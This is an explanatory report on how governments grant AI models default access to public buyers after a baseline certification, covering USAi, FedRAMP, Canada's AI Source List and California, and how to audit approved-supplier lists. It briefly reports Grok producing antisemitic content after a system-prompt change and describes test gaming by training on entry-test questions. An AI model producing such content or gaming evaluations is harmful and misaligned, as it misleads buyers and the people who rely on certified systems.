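# Default Market Access for AI Models That Pass a Baseline Certification: Risks, Monitoring and Recertification

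## How passing a test gives AI models access to government buyers

Default market access lets government bodies buy or use an AI product once it has passed one shared check, without each repeating the assessment. Governments have long bought software, cloud storage and consultancy from central lists in roughly this way. Since 2025 the US federal government has taken a similar approach to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

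The shared check produces a baseline certification, which is a finding that a product or supplier met a minimum standard when it was tested. For example, a testing team might find in March that a chatbot reliably refuses to write hate speech. That finding certifies the chatbot as it was in March. Certification may lead to default access, which lets public bodies buy or use the product without each doing a new full assessment. A tax office with default access could start using the chatbot in June without running its own tests.

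Hardly any scheme grants full default market access. Most certify something narrower than a model's behaviour, such as the security of the cloud service that hosts it or the credentials of the firm that sells it. Most also leave the buying agency with duties of its own. Anyone judging a scheme therefore has to find out what the assessors checked and what a pass permits.

### From the entry test to daily use

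The central buyer in the US federal government is the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies to use. GSA also runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try out and use language models from several companies. Before a model appears on USAi, a GSA team gives it an entry test. Separately, the company that hosts the model pays for an independent assessment of its cloud security under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which does not overlap with GSA's test.

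The next step is a place on an approved list, a register of suppliers or products that have passed an entry check and that public bodies may buy from. The main federal list is the Multiple Award Schedule, to which GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in August 2025. Some governments fill their lists by pre-qualification, which means checking suppliers against minimum criteria before they have a particular contract to award. For example, a health ministry might vet a dozen AI firms before it has planned a project.

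List-keepers can consider more than test results. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* quotes a GSA official describing the agency as a "curator of sorts" for USAi, with American-made models as the main focus. A product can also be removed without failing a test. On February 27, 2026, GSA (2026) announced that it was removing Anthropic, the maker of Claude, from both USAi and the Schedule because President Trump had directed all agencies to stop using the company's technology. A federal court paused that directive on March 26, and GSA put Anthropic back. An agency that had built a service on Claude would have faced the same disruption as if the model had failed a safety test.

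The agency then makes a call-off, which is a single purchase from an approved list or framework agreement. For example, a regional office makes a call-off when it orders 500 chatbot licences through the Schedule. Responsibility for checking the product now moves to the agency. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said that users of USAi have an obligation to "vet and verify and validate" what the market offers, and that the platform's scores give them a baseline for doing so (FedScoop, *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*, 2025). The agency must also decide whether the system may run on its own network, a decision known in federal practice as an authorization to operate.

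Employees use the models on USAi through a chatbot, and programmers connect them to other software. Administrators have a console to compare models, control who uses which and write their own tests. According to FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025), the platform adds no governance limits to those already in the models, so each agency either sets its own guardrails or relies on the vendor's. Each agency also gets its own copy of the platform and its own usage data, and Shive told FedScoop that GSA deliberately keeps itself from seeing other agencies' data. There are good reasons for this separation, but it means the team that ran the entry test can't directly see how a model behaves afterwards. The agency using the model can see this, but may never have tested the model itself.

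One of several risks in that gap is drift, a change after approval in how a system behaves or performs. Drift can result from changes to the system or to the conditions in which it is used. In 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler content after someone apparently added a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user types. This sort of change doesn't require retraining the model, and a certificate issued a week earlier would not have reflected it.

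Test gaming means raising a test result without improving the quality the test is meant to measure. For example, a developer that trains its model on questions copied from the entry test will raise the model's score without giving the agency a better model.

Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs so much that the buyer stays even when a better or safer choice exists. Recent offers to federal agencies show how this might begin. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available under deals priced between $0.47 and $1 per agency, which FedScoop reported were about to expire in the summer of 2026. The next ChatGPT agreement, which GSA expected to take effect on October 1, 2026, charges by consumption at a 50% discount and runs for 27 months. An agency would be locked in if it had rebuilt its casework around a $1 chatbot and then paid the metered price because switching would cost even more.

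### Four schemes, from most to least automatic

The schemes compared here are USAi, FedRAMP, Canada's AI Source List and the vendor certifications that California's governor ordered officials to design in March 2026. Ranking them by how automatic access is takes some judgement, particularly in the middle of the ranking, because they check very different things.

| Scheme | What the entry check covers | What a pass allows | What the buyer still does |
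|---|---|---|---|
| USAi (US federal) | A model's safety, question-answering and resistance to attack | Staff of participating agencies can use the model on the platform | Vets the model for its own tasks; buys separately for use elsewhere |
| FedRAMP (US federal) | The security of a cloud service | Agencies can reuse the security assessment | Authorizes the system on its own network; runs the purchase |
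| AI Source List (Canada) | A supplier, through an invitation to qualify | Departments can bring the supplier into a shortened procurement | Judges the product; awards the contract |
| Executive Order N-5-26 (California) | A vendor's own account of its safeguards, if the state adopts the idea | Nothing so far | Everything |

USAi comes closest to default access because an agency that has joined can give its staff a model without a separate purchase. GSA launched the platform in August 2025, and more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). It was free at first, but agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

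GSA puts a model through three evaluations before making it available. One tests safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech. Another measures how well it answers questions. The third is red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to see how well it holds up. FedScoop reported no pass mark for any of them. Agency administrators get something closer to a comparison table than a certificate. They can see GSA's evaluation data and choose the "best" model by cost, speed, usability or sensitivity to bias.

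How thorough those evaluations need to be depends on what USAi is for, and GSA's officials have not described its purpose consistently. In September 2025 FedScoop reported that Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, did not expect agencies to use USAi in the long term. They would try a model there and then buy it through the normal federal marketplace, with whatever checks that involves. In December he told FedTech that USAi was designed for "operational and production settings". MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (May 2026) reports that he described it as a baseline level of access to models that agencies could add to what they already had. A light entry test is reasonable if agencies use USAi only to try models, since a fuller assessment comes later. But if they run production work on it, some models may never be tested again.

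FedRAMP is a government-wide programme that assesses the security of cloud services in a standard way, so that every agency can reuse the results. In August 2025 GSA announced that the programme would prioritise conversational AI services. To qualify, a service had to be an enterprise-grade product with demand inside government, already be on the Multiple Award Schedule, and be able to meet the requirements of a faster pilot process, called 20x, within two months. Automated validation of security settings was meant to cut the wait from months to a few weeks.

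None of those conditions concerns whether the model's answers are right. A chatbot with FedRAMP authorization runs on a cloud service that has met the programme's security requirements, but it may still invent case law. The word "authorized" can mislead buyers into thinking that the AI itself has been evaluated. Authorization also doesn't include permission to operate, which each agency grants for itself. Because the two are easily confused, FedRAMP (2026) proposed in January 2026 to give its authorizations new names and numbered levels that would distinguish them clearly from the agencies' own. Another of its January proposals would let agencies start quick pilots of low-risk applications based on security assessments made under outside frameworks. That would make access more automatic, and it would rely on checks that FedRAMP did not design.

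Canada's AI Source List qualifies firms, which join by answering an invitation to qualify. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the federal purchasing department, set it up with the Treasury Board Secretariat. The Government of Canada's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers* sorts the firms into bands that cap the value of the work they can receive at C$1 million, C$4 million or C$37.5 million before taxes. Departments can then launch a streamlined procurement using the listed firms. The scheme ranks below FedRAMP because departments still have to run that procurement, though the order is debatable because the Source List shortens the purchase and FedRAMP does not. FedRAMP spares an agency most of one technical review, while the Source List resolves no technical questions about the product.

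The list has more than 200 entries. They include Cohere, which develops language models, but also McKinsey, Mastercard and a training company, so being listed is hardly a finding about any particular model. Suppliers may also promise to ask their government clients for the results of the algorithmic impact assessment, the questionnaire Canadian departments use to rate the risk of an automated system. The promise is not binding, departments ignore it when they award contracts, and most firms on the list have not made it.

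California's scheme does not yet give vendors access to government buyers. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on March 30, gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting. Vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this is self-certification. No one would test a model, but a company that misdescribed its safeguards could later face action under the laws on false claims and contracting fraud. This gives vendors a reason to describe their policies truthfully but much less reason to check whether those policies work.

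The 120 days ran out in late July, but the state does not appear to have published the recommendations. Newsom's next order on AI, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) of September 18, mentions N-5-26 in its preamble but does not report any resulting certification. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out separate recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development and deployment, and gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. These duties would apply to developers whether or not they sell to the state, so it would be wrong to treat the November recommendations as the outcome of the procurement order.

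California already has a more automatic route for one class of purchase. Under the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services SITeS Procurement Process for GenAI*, a state department that wants an eligible office tool for a low-risk use fills in a risk assessment, keeps it on file without sending it to the Department of Technology, and buys from an existing state contract. For moderate-risk and high-risk uses, it must send in the assessment and wait for a review, and for high-risk uses it must also consult the Department of Technology. The amount of checking depends on the intended use, so a department could buy a chatbot for drafting memos without a review but need one to buy the same chatbot for screening benefit claims. None of the other three schemes makes that distinction at the point of entry. The weakness of California's process is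 that the buyer rates its own risk and saves time if it chooses a low rating.

### How a voluntary test becomes a condition of sale

All of these schemes are explicitly gateways to government business, but a test can also become one without anyone announcing it. The US government now has a voluntary testing programme for the most capable AI models, and Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that federal purchasing could make it compulsory in practice.

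The programme comes from an executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed in the spring of 2026. The order told officials to build a classified benchmark for deciding whether a model is a "covered frontier model", a decision made by the director of the National Security Agency. Under a voluntary framework, due by August 1, a developer could ask for a determination and give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had set the limit at 90 days. The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licence for releasing a model. OpenAI still said within days that it would take part, which Tillipman attributes partly to the leading developers already selling to the government and wanting to sell it more.

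Tillipman describes three ways in which a purchaser's preference can harden:

- Congress can write it into purchasing law. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act made agencies buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other large buyers then began asking for the same documents.
- The White House can turn an order into contract terms. Trump's order against "woke AI" led to a budget office memorandum, and the Department of Energy then made compliance with its principles "material" to winning a contract and getting paid.
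- An individual agency can do it with no rule at all, by giving credit for participation when it scores bids. A main contractor can demand the same of the companies that supply it.

A preference of this kind usually starts as what Tillipman calls a discriminator, which improves a bidder's score, before it becomes a requirement for every bidder. The discriminator may change behaviour sooner than the requirement, since no competitor wants to be the only one without the credential. It also affects companies that never sign a federal contract, because a contractor can pass the government's terms on to the developer of a model used in its product.

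The main precedent is FedRAMP, which began as guidance from the White House budget office, became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and later entered statute. Tillipman's other example, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, suggests a slower process. It dates back to a 2010 executive order, and industry resistance narrowed it and delayed it for years. Tillipman's argument about frontier testing is still a forecast based on these parallels, because Tillipman does not identify any tender that already rewards bidders for taking part. The forecast is plausible given how much agencies depend on others' technical judgement.

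An agreement from March 2026 brought federal testing and federal buying closer together. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office that tests AI models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), will help GSA develop ways to evaluate models in the real work that agencies do on USAi, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The planned products include guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring it afterwards. GSA adds that other agencies will get checklists they can use themselves. CAISI had already been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements since 2024, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them.

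Neither body requires a CAISI test for joining USAi or the Schedule. The agreement gives GSA testing methods, and a buyer would be wrong to treat it as federal approval of the models. Still, the government's testers are now helping to shape the place where agencies choose their models, which is how a credential starts to influence purchases. Tillipman sees the agreement as a sign that reliance on central evaluation is becoming formal.

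The "covered" label could also mislead buyers. It is a risk warning for models capable enough to need special handling, and a model can receive it without meeting any standard of quality or safety. Developers will still be able to tell buyers that their models went through the government's evaluation. Buyers will have little to check that claim against, because the threshold is classified, and in June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the order took effect. Tillipman accepts that the test questions should stay secret, since developers would game a published set almost at once, but objects to hiding the standard as well. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method, with the classified details in a restricted annex, and accredit outside assessors to apply it.

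### The case for default access

Supporters' first argument for shared certification is that it avoids duplicate work. If twenty agencies each run a full security review of the same cloud service, the government pays for twenty reviews and learns roughly what it would have learned from one. GSA promoted USAi as a place to test new technology "without duplicating resources", and in its statement on the CAISI agreement it also promised less repeated effort and lower costs. The argument is sound for questions that have the same answer for every buyer, such as whether a data centre encrypts its files. It does not extend to questions such as whether a model gives accurate advice about veterans' pensions, which only the agency that pays those pensions is likely to ask.

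The savings are also harder to establish than the principle. FedScoop cites an estimate that limited-time AI offers have saved the government $1.4 billion, but that figure comes from vendor discounts and would have been the same if every agency had repeated every review.

Supporters argue more convincingly that agency purchasing teams generally cannot assess the cyber capabilities of an advanced model. Tillipman, who is critical of how the new federal framework operates, agrees. The teams lack the expertise, the test environments and the access to classified information about threats. Without a shared assessment, they would often have to rely on a poor one of their own or on the vendor's marketing. This is a reason for central testing even if it saves no money.

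Speed also matters to supporters. Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, told a conference in June 2026 that pilot projects tend to "just kind of go nowhere", and that agencies need a secure place to judge whether a tool is safe before they can use it at scale, MeriTalk reported. The faster FedRAMP process addresses the same complaint. Delay can also cause harm that cautious officials seldom have to account for, such as when staff paste government documents into public chatbots because nothing approved is available. Whitman has made a similar argument, saying that public tools raise fears about sensitive material that a government platform can ease.

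The last argument is that a single certificate accepted by every agency should help small companies more than large ones, because small companies often cannot afford to satisfy many agencies one at a time. Canada's list gives this some support, since a great many of its suppliers are start-ups. FedRAMP's history is less encouraging. Companies have had to pay for independent assessments, and on the traditional route they also needed an agency to sponsor them. Some lost their sponsors unexpectedly in 2025. In its January proposals, FedRAMP offered those companies a temporary path without a sponsor and asked for assessment costs to be reported. The faster route for AI favoured enterprise products that were already on the Schedule, where new firms do not usually start. Canada's list is open to small suppliers partly because Canada does not test their products, and a deeper entry test would bring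 back some of the cost that kept them out.

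## What the records of approved-supplier lists show

After a few years, an approved-supplier list has a history of admissions, agency spending and possibly removals that an auditor can examine. Canada, the UK and the US all run lists this old. They publish plenty about which suppliers were admitted, some information about which ones made sales, and very little about how the products performed afterwards. An auditor can still learn a good deal from these lists by asking modest, precise questions.

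### Seven fields and three measures

The audit starts with a spreadsheet that has one row per listed product, or one per supplier if the list approves firms. It needs seven fields:

- Entry date.
- Last assessment, meaning the day someone last examined the product against the standard. A renewed form or a paid fee does not count.
- Version assessed, next to the version now on sale.
- Call-offs, with the buyer, date and value of each. Without the buyer's name, the list-keeper cannot warn anyone when a product fails.
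- Incidents, meaning failures that a buyer, user or supplier reported after entry.
- Suspensions, with the start, end and reason.
- Removals, with a note of whether the list-keeper expelled the supplier or the supplier left.

An auditor can calculate three measures from these fields. The first is the median time since last assessment for products still on the list. The second is removals per listed year, which is the number of products the list-keeper expelled divided by the total time that all products, including those that have since left, have spent on the list. Dividing by time lets the auditor compare a young list with an old one. The third is the share of spending that goes to the largest suppliers, and the auditor has to decide in advance how many suppliers count as the largest.

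The list below and its ten suppliers are invented. The list opened on January 1, 2021, and the audit date is January 1, 2026. Every entry and exit falls on January 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Invented supplier | Entered | Last assessed | Version assessed / on sale | Call-offs | Spending | Incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2021 | Jan 2021 | 1 / 4 | 41 | $5.2m | 3 | Listed |
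| B | 2021 | Jan 2024 | 3 / 3 | 22 | $2.6m | 1 | Listed; suspended Oct–Dec 2023 |
| C | 2023 | Jan 2023 | 1 / 2 | 9 | $0.9m | 0 | Listed |
| D | 2022 | Jan 2022 | 1 / 1 | 0 | $0 | 0 | Listed |
| E | 2022 | Jul 2025 | 2 / 2 | 6 | $0.6m | 0 | Listed |
| F | 2023 | Jan 2023 | 1 / 2 | 3 | $0.3m | 0 | Listed |
| G | 2023 | Jan 2023 | 1 / 1 | 4 | $0.2m | 2 | Expelled Jan 2025 |
| H | 2024 | Jan 2024 | 1 / 2 | 2 | $0.2m | 0 | Listed |
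| I | 2024 | Jan 2024 | 1 / 1 | 0 | $0 | 0 | Withdrew Jan 2025 |
| J | 2025 | Jan 2025 | 1 / 1 | 0 | $0 | 0 | Listed |

Eight suppliers remain. The times since their last assessments are 0.5, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 years, with a median of 2.5 years.

The ten suppliers have spent a combined 30 years on the list (5 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1). The list-keeper expelled one, G, so the rate is 1 ÷ 30, or about 0.03 removals per listed year. Supplier I left voluntarily, which doesn't count as a removal, though the auditor should ask why it left. B's time under suspension counts toward the 30 years because B stayed on the list.

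Buyers spent $10 million, of which A and B took $7.8 million. The share of the two largest suppliers is therefore 78%.

The row for A looks alarming, although none of these results does alone. A receives more than half the spending, has had three incidents, and sells version 4 under an approval based on a check of version 1. The median does not reflect this because it gives A the same weight as D, which has sold nothing. Weighting each listed supplier's time since assessment by its spending raises the average from 2.6 years to 3.6. Where a list has sales figures, this weighted average is worth the few extra minutes it takes to calculate.

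The removal rate needs more caution, because one removal in 30 listed years is too few to estimate it precisely. If removals happen at random, the true annual rate could plausibly lie anywhere from below 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 5. A long record on a big list would narrow that range, but a worse problem is that the rate depends on how often products go bad, how often the list-keeper notices, and how often it then acts. Suppose two lists have 100 products each. On one, two products go bad every year and the list-keeper catches and removes both. On the other, 20 go bad and the list-keeper catches and removes two. Both lists would show the same removal rate.

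To interpret a low removal rate, an auditor needs to know how many listed products the list-keeper re-examined and how many of those failed. A low rate is encouraging if the list-keeper re-examined half its products last year, but uninformative if it re-examined none.

### Who joins Canada's list, and who leaves

Canada's AI Source List is the easiest of the government lists to audit for entries, because officials published its successive versions in a public tender notice. The first round closed on November 5, 2018. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Artificial intelligence source list*, it drew 87 responses and 74 suppliers pre-qualified, a pass rate of 85%.

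The criteria concern a firm's track record. CanadaBuys' tender notice, *AI-IA Artificial Intelligence Source List*, includes suppliers' questions from early 2020 and the government's answers. A supplier had to show AI work it had delivered in the previous three years, with at least one reference for each project. The top of the list's three bands required five projects. Unfinished projects didn't count, and a supplier could not count four milestones of one project as four projects.

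The list had 82 suppliers in the first quarter of 2020 and 114 two years later. In that time one supplier, the Montreal company Element AI, disappeared from the list. That is one exit in roughly 200 supplier-years, or 0.005 exits per supplier per year. The notice gives no reason, but the likely explanation is that ServiceNow, another firm on the list, had agreed to buy Element AI in November 2020. Canada is therefore not known to have expelled any supplier for poor work in those two years.

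Later exits are harder to interpret. The last version of the list in the old notice has 121 suppliers and is undated, though it must come after early 2022. By October 2026, 23 of those names were missing from the list that the Government of Canada now publishes. Even spread over four and a half years, that is nearly 5% a year, far above the earlier rate. Some firms may have changed their names, closed, been bought, or not followed when the government moved the invitation to a new procurement system. The public record does not distinguish these exits from expulsions for bad work.

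Comparing versions of the list also reveals changes that the current one doesn't show. Over a few amendments, Novacene AI moved from Band 1 to Band 2, back to Band 1 and then to Band 2 again, which may just be a clerical error. It is now in Band 3. More consequentially, the government raised the Band 1 ceiling from C$500,000 to C$1 million. The amendment mentions no new check on firms already in the band, so they became eligible for contracts up to twice as large on the evidence they had supplied for the smaller ones.

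The current list has 246 rows. Two of them, "Long View" and "LongView Systems Corp.", look like the same Calgary firm, and one supplier has no band. The columns show each firm's type, sector, stage, headquarters and band, and whether it has made the voluntary commitment on impact assessments. The list has no entry dates, dates of last assessment or sales figures, so none of the three measures can come from it alone.

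The old versions allow a rough estimate of how out of date the approvals are. Of the 82 suppliers on the early 2020 list, 62 were still there in October 2026. They qualified with projects finished by January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out. Some have since moved up a band, presumably by showing newer work. The public record contains no sign that anyone has reassessed the others.

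It is also hard to find out who won contracts. The first contract came in July 2019. The Government of Canada's *Artificial intelligence source list* names nine departments that have bought through the list, including Health Canada and Transport Canada, but not the winning firms or the amounts. The Investigative Journalism Foundation still found dozens of small and medium-sized businesses trying to join in the hope of better odds of winning government work. The list-keeper could show whether joining improves those odds by adding a column for contracts won. Until then, an auditor has to match 246 names against the government's separate contract disclosures.

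### How many listed suppliers sell anything

The UK has the sales figures that Canada lacks, at least for cloud services. British public bodies have bought cloud hosting, software and support through a catalogue called G-Cloud since 2012. The government replaces it with a new numbered version every year or two, and suppliers have to apply again.

Many suppliers on G-Cloud, the UK government's catalogue of cloud services, never sell anything through it. When the sixth version opened in February 2015 with 1,453 companies, 455 businesses, or 31% of suppliers, had made a sale through the catalogue to date, according to The Register's *Just one in three G Cloud suppliers have won ANY business* (2015). The data company Tussell later found that 480 of 3,474 suppliers, or 14%, had won business through a version that ran for the 12 months to July 2019, as reported in UKAuthority's *Most companies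 fail to sell through G-Cloud*. For G-Cloud 14, which has now expired, Stotles' *Procurement Monthly* (2026) found no sign of a call-off contract for 2,126 of the 3,831 suppliers it could trace, or 55.5%.

In all three analyses, most suppliers on the list had sold nothing through it in the period examined. The figures of 31%, 14% and 44% can't be read as a trend, because the 2015 figure covers three years of sales, the 2019 figure covers one version over 12 months, and Stotles added contract award notices to the spending data.

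Sales are even more concentrated. CRN's *Two thirds of G-Cloud suppliers yet to earn a penny*, published shortly before the sixth version, found that 25 suppliers had taken half of all sales. Those 25 were about 2% of the roughly 1,260 suppliers on the fifth version.

If every applicant to a list of AI products had to pass a deep entry test, most of the testing effort would go to products that nobody buys. Retesting the 25 biggest sellers every year would cover half the spending for a small fraction of the work. But a supplier with a large share of sales is also the hardest to remove, because many agencies would lose a service on the same day.

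The sales data also has a weakness because it comes from the suppliers, who are supposed to report their sales every month through an online portal. Computer Weekly's *Non-compliant G-Cloud suppliers escape spend data sharing fines* reports that a freedom of information request showed the government was not fining those who failed to do so. Officials defended this by saying that other deterrents had worked. A blank in the record might mean that a supplier sold nothing or that it never sent in its figures.

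Stotles' work gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. Going by spending data alone, 2,299 suppliers on G-Cloud 14 had won nothing. Award notices showed that 173 of these had won something, so at least 7.5% were wrongly counted. Stotles sells procurement intelligence to suppliers and has a commercial interest in showing that those without a sales plan do badly, but the overall picture agrees with what others found years earlier.

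The UK also has a purchasing system specifically for AI, but outsiders can see much less of it. The Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes an arrangement that will run until February 2029 and that suppliers can join at any time. Only people who register as buyers and log in can see which suppliers are on it, and the agency's page gives no sales figures. When the system was being set up, the agency, then called the Crown Commercial Service, forecast spending of £25 million in the first year and £50 million in the second, but guaranteed no supplier any work. The forecast shows what officials hoped for, so an auditor can't use it in place of a record of call-offs.

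Under the buyer's instructions, a buyer filters the suppliers by its needs, exports a shortlist and invites everyone on it to compete. The shortlist expires after two working days because new suppliers may have joined, and leaving out an eligible supplier could breach procurement law. A buyer therefore can't decline to invite a listed firm just because it has private doubts. Being listed gives a supplier little assurance of revenue but a fairly firm right to be considered. If the list-keeper admits a bad supplier, each buyer has to deal with the problem in its own evaluation.

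### Whether listed suppliers answer the phone

FedRAMP keeps a public register, the Marketplace, of the cloud services in its security programme. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that only a little more than 350 services had completed the process by the autumn of 2024, after 13 years. In the following fiscal year, it authorized 131 services by its traditional route and another 13 through its faster 20x pilot, which together equal about 40% of the total from those 13 years.

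To work through a backlog of nearly 90 services, FedRAMP moved almost its entire staff onto it and changed the purpose of the final review. Reviewers had previously tried to eliminate all risk, but now they concentrated on giving agencies the information they needed to judge it. This may well have been the right decision, since approvals had been taking a year or more. However, a service that entered in 2023 and one that entered in 2025 went through different final reviews, though both carry the same label. An auditor should split the list by entry date before comparing anything.

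The figure of 350 is the number of services. Other published figures are totals of the agencies' own authorizations, and a popular service can have dozens of those. By coincidence, agencies also granted about 350 new authorizations in fiscal 2025 that reused an existing assessment. The number of authorizations that reuse an assessment is the closest thing FedRAMP has to a measure of default access.

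What suppliers did after joining the list was mostly unknown until 2026, when FedRAMP began testing whether the companies on its list read their email. Late in 2025, it had tried to reach cloud providers about an emergency directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US civilian cyber defence agency. The messages systematically failed to arrive because providers had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP responded by requiring every provider to keep a working security inbox, which it tests every quarter.

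On March 9, 2026, FedRAMP wrote to all 635 listed services in a drill of the emergency inbox. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that 80% responded, and that 93% of those met the deadline. About 127 services therefore did not respond, and roughly three in four responded on time. The response rate was highest, at 88%, among services approved for the most sensitive data, and lowest, at 77%, among the 446 services at the moderate level, the largest group. FedRAMP concluded that the inbox was "working as intended". That seems generous for an emergency channel when one service in five did not respond, though it was better to learn this in a drill than in a real emergency.

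FedRAMP then raised the penalties on a schedule it had set in advance, adding public notice in March, removal from the Marketplace in May, and a three-month ban on returning in July. In the July test, the first with immediate consequences, 652 services (99%) responded and ten did not.

The ten include products from Accenture Federal Services, CGI Federal and Forcepoint, all established government contractors, as well as a security robot from Knightscope. FedRAMP (2026) emailed their security contacts on July 7. It wrote again on July 10 and 13 and twice on July 14, looked for other contacts in its files, and asked the agencies that used the services to help. Nobody replied. FedRAMP then named the ten publicly and said they would lose their certification on August 5 unless they produced a plan by August 4.

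Agencies could buy ten products whose makers nobody could reach in an emergency, and the ordinary certification process had not revealed this. This does not prove that any of the ten services was insecure.

The improvement from 80% to 99% is probably a success for enforcement, but the two figures are not quite comparable because the July total appears to include providers that answered late, perhaps after several reminders. FedRAMP did not name the late providers or publish response times, so the share that answered promptly in July, which is what would matter in an emergency, is unknown.

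FedRAMP's index of public notices, which runs to December 1, 2026, also has no entry on what happened after the August deadline. A reader can't tell from these notices whether FedRAMP revoked ten certifications or none, and so can't calculate the programme's removal rate even for the one episode in which it named its targets.

Any list-keeper could copy the test. It takes little effort, every supplier can take it at once, and the result is hard to dispute. The test message can also include other questions. In March, FedRAMP asked providers whether they had met a new requirement to publish secure settings, and 91% of those who responded said they had. The keeper of an AI list could use the same message to ask which model version each supplier now sells, which would fill in one of the emptiest columns in the audit. The answers would be self-reported, and suppliers who don't reply probably differ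 from those who do.

### What auditors found behind the authorizations

A register can show that a review took place without showing whether it was done well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined some of the review files.

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) examined the paperwork for selected cloud services at four agencies: the Department of Health and Human Services, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Agency for International Development, and GSA, which runs FedRAMP. A complete file should explain who is responsible for each security control, how the controls work, what the tests found, and how the agency will fix any weaknesses. It should also contain the agency's letter authorizing the service, and the agency should send a copy of that letter to FedRAMP.

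All four agencies had recorded who was responsible for what, but GAO rated the security plans incomplete at three of them. The same three had not properly summarized their test results. The plans for fixing weaknesses were incomplete at all four. GSA, which runs the programme, was among the agencies with gaps in three of the five elements.

The missing letters matter because FedRAMP uses them to know which agencies use a service, and therefore whom to tell when it revokes a certification or a provider has a breach. They serve the same purpose as the buyer's name in the invented list above. GSA was the only one of the four that fully satisfied GAO on this point.

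GAO also found that agencies were bypassing the list. Agency authorizations through FedRAMP rose from 390 to 926 between June 2017 and July 2019, but 15 of the 24 agencies surveyed said they did not always use the programme. One was using 90 cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized, and the other 14 were using 157 between them. The White House budget office required agencies to use FedRAMP but did not effectively monitor whether they did. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that nine agencies still reported using unauthorized services and that the budget office had not yet set up adequate monitoring.

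An audit that begins with the approved-supplier list will miss incidents on unlisted services, because the list's records don't include them. The records can therefore understate how many incidents the government has had. Auditors should also check an agency's invoices to see how many of the products it buys are on the list.

In its 2024 audit, GAO also tried to establish what an authorization costs. Estimates from agencies and providers ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, and there was little data on actual costs. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed having assessment costs reported, which might have helped, but it dropped the idea the following month after public comment. Providers also told GAO that the independent assessors were inconsistent, which raises questions about how the programme chooses and pays them.

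The most recent audit, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), examined how agencies monitor cloud services once they are running. FedRAMP requires providers to keep sending security reports, such as vulnerability scan results, to the agencies that use their services, but this only works if the agencies read them. The audit covered eight systems, two at each of four agencies, and found complete continuous monitoring for three. The State Department and the Small Business Administration each had a system for which they could not show that they had reviewed the provider's reports. The Department of Veterans Affairs had read the reports but had no evidence that it collected or reviewed activity logs for either of its systems.

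The contracts for three of the eight systems also did not fully define how well the service had to perform, how to measure its performance, and what would happen if it fell short. An agency with such a contract has trouble recording poor performance because it lacks a complete standard to judge the service against.

The Department of Transportation met every requirement for both of its systems, so the requirements can be met. GAO chose its agencies partly at random but warns that eight systems cannot represent the whole government. It also judged agencies on the documents they could produce, so it may have missed monitoring that agencies did but did not record. Still, GAO had found similar gaps at four other agencies in 2023. Cloud security is a mature field with scanners, logs and standard report formats. No standard format exists for reporting whether a chatbot's answers have got worse,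 so agencies that struggle to read a monthly vulnerability scan are unlikely to do better with these reports.

### A list whose keeper goes back to look

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run an approved list for medicines since 2001. UN agencies and other international buyers use it when they purchase drugs for diseases such as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, so being listed can give a product access to a very large market. WHO calls the process prequalification, and it is much more thorough than the supplier checks that governments usually call by that name. WHO's experts assess the evidence for each product, and its inspectors visit the factories and the laboratories that ran the studies.

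After approval, WHO also reinspects sites at intervals that depend on the risk, requires manufacturers to report changes to a product, and reviews each product for requalification after about five years. It publishes inspection reports, as well as notices when it has serious concerns about a site or suspends a product, so an auditor can compare suspensions with the inspections that led to them. Neither the Canadian list nor the British sales figures include a count of re-examinations, so few exits could mean either that the suppliers are good or that no one checked them.

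The best-known removals came in 2004, at the height of the effort to get cheap HIV drugs to Africa. WHO removed several antiretrovirals made by the Indian companies Cipla and Ranbaxy from its list after inspectors found that the contract laboratories that ran the companies' bioequivalence studies did not meet the required standards. These studies test whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. Cipla supplied new studies, and WHO relisted its products before the end of the year. Ranbaxy withdrew its remaining antiretrovirals from the list that November while it had the studies redone.

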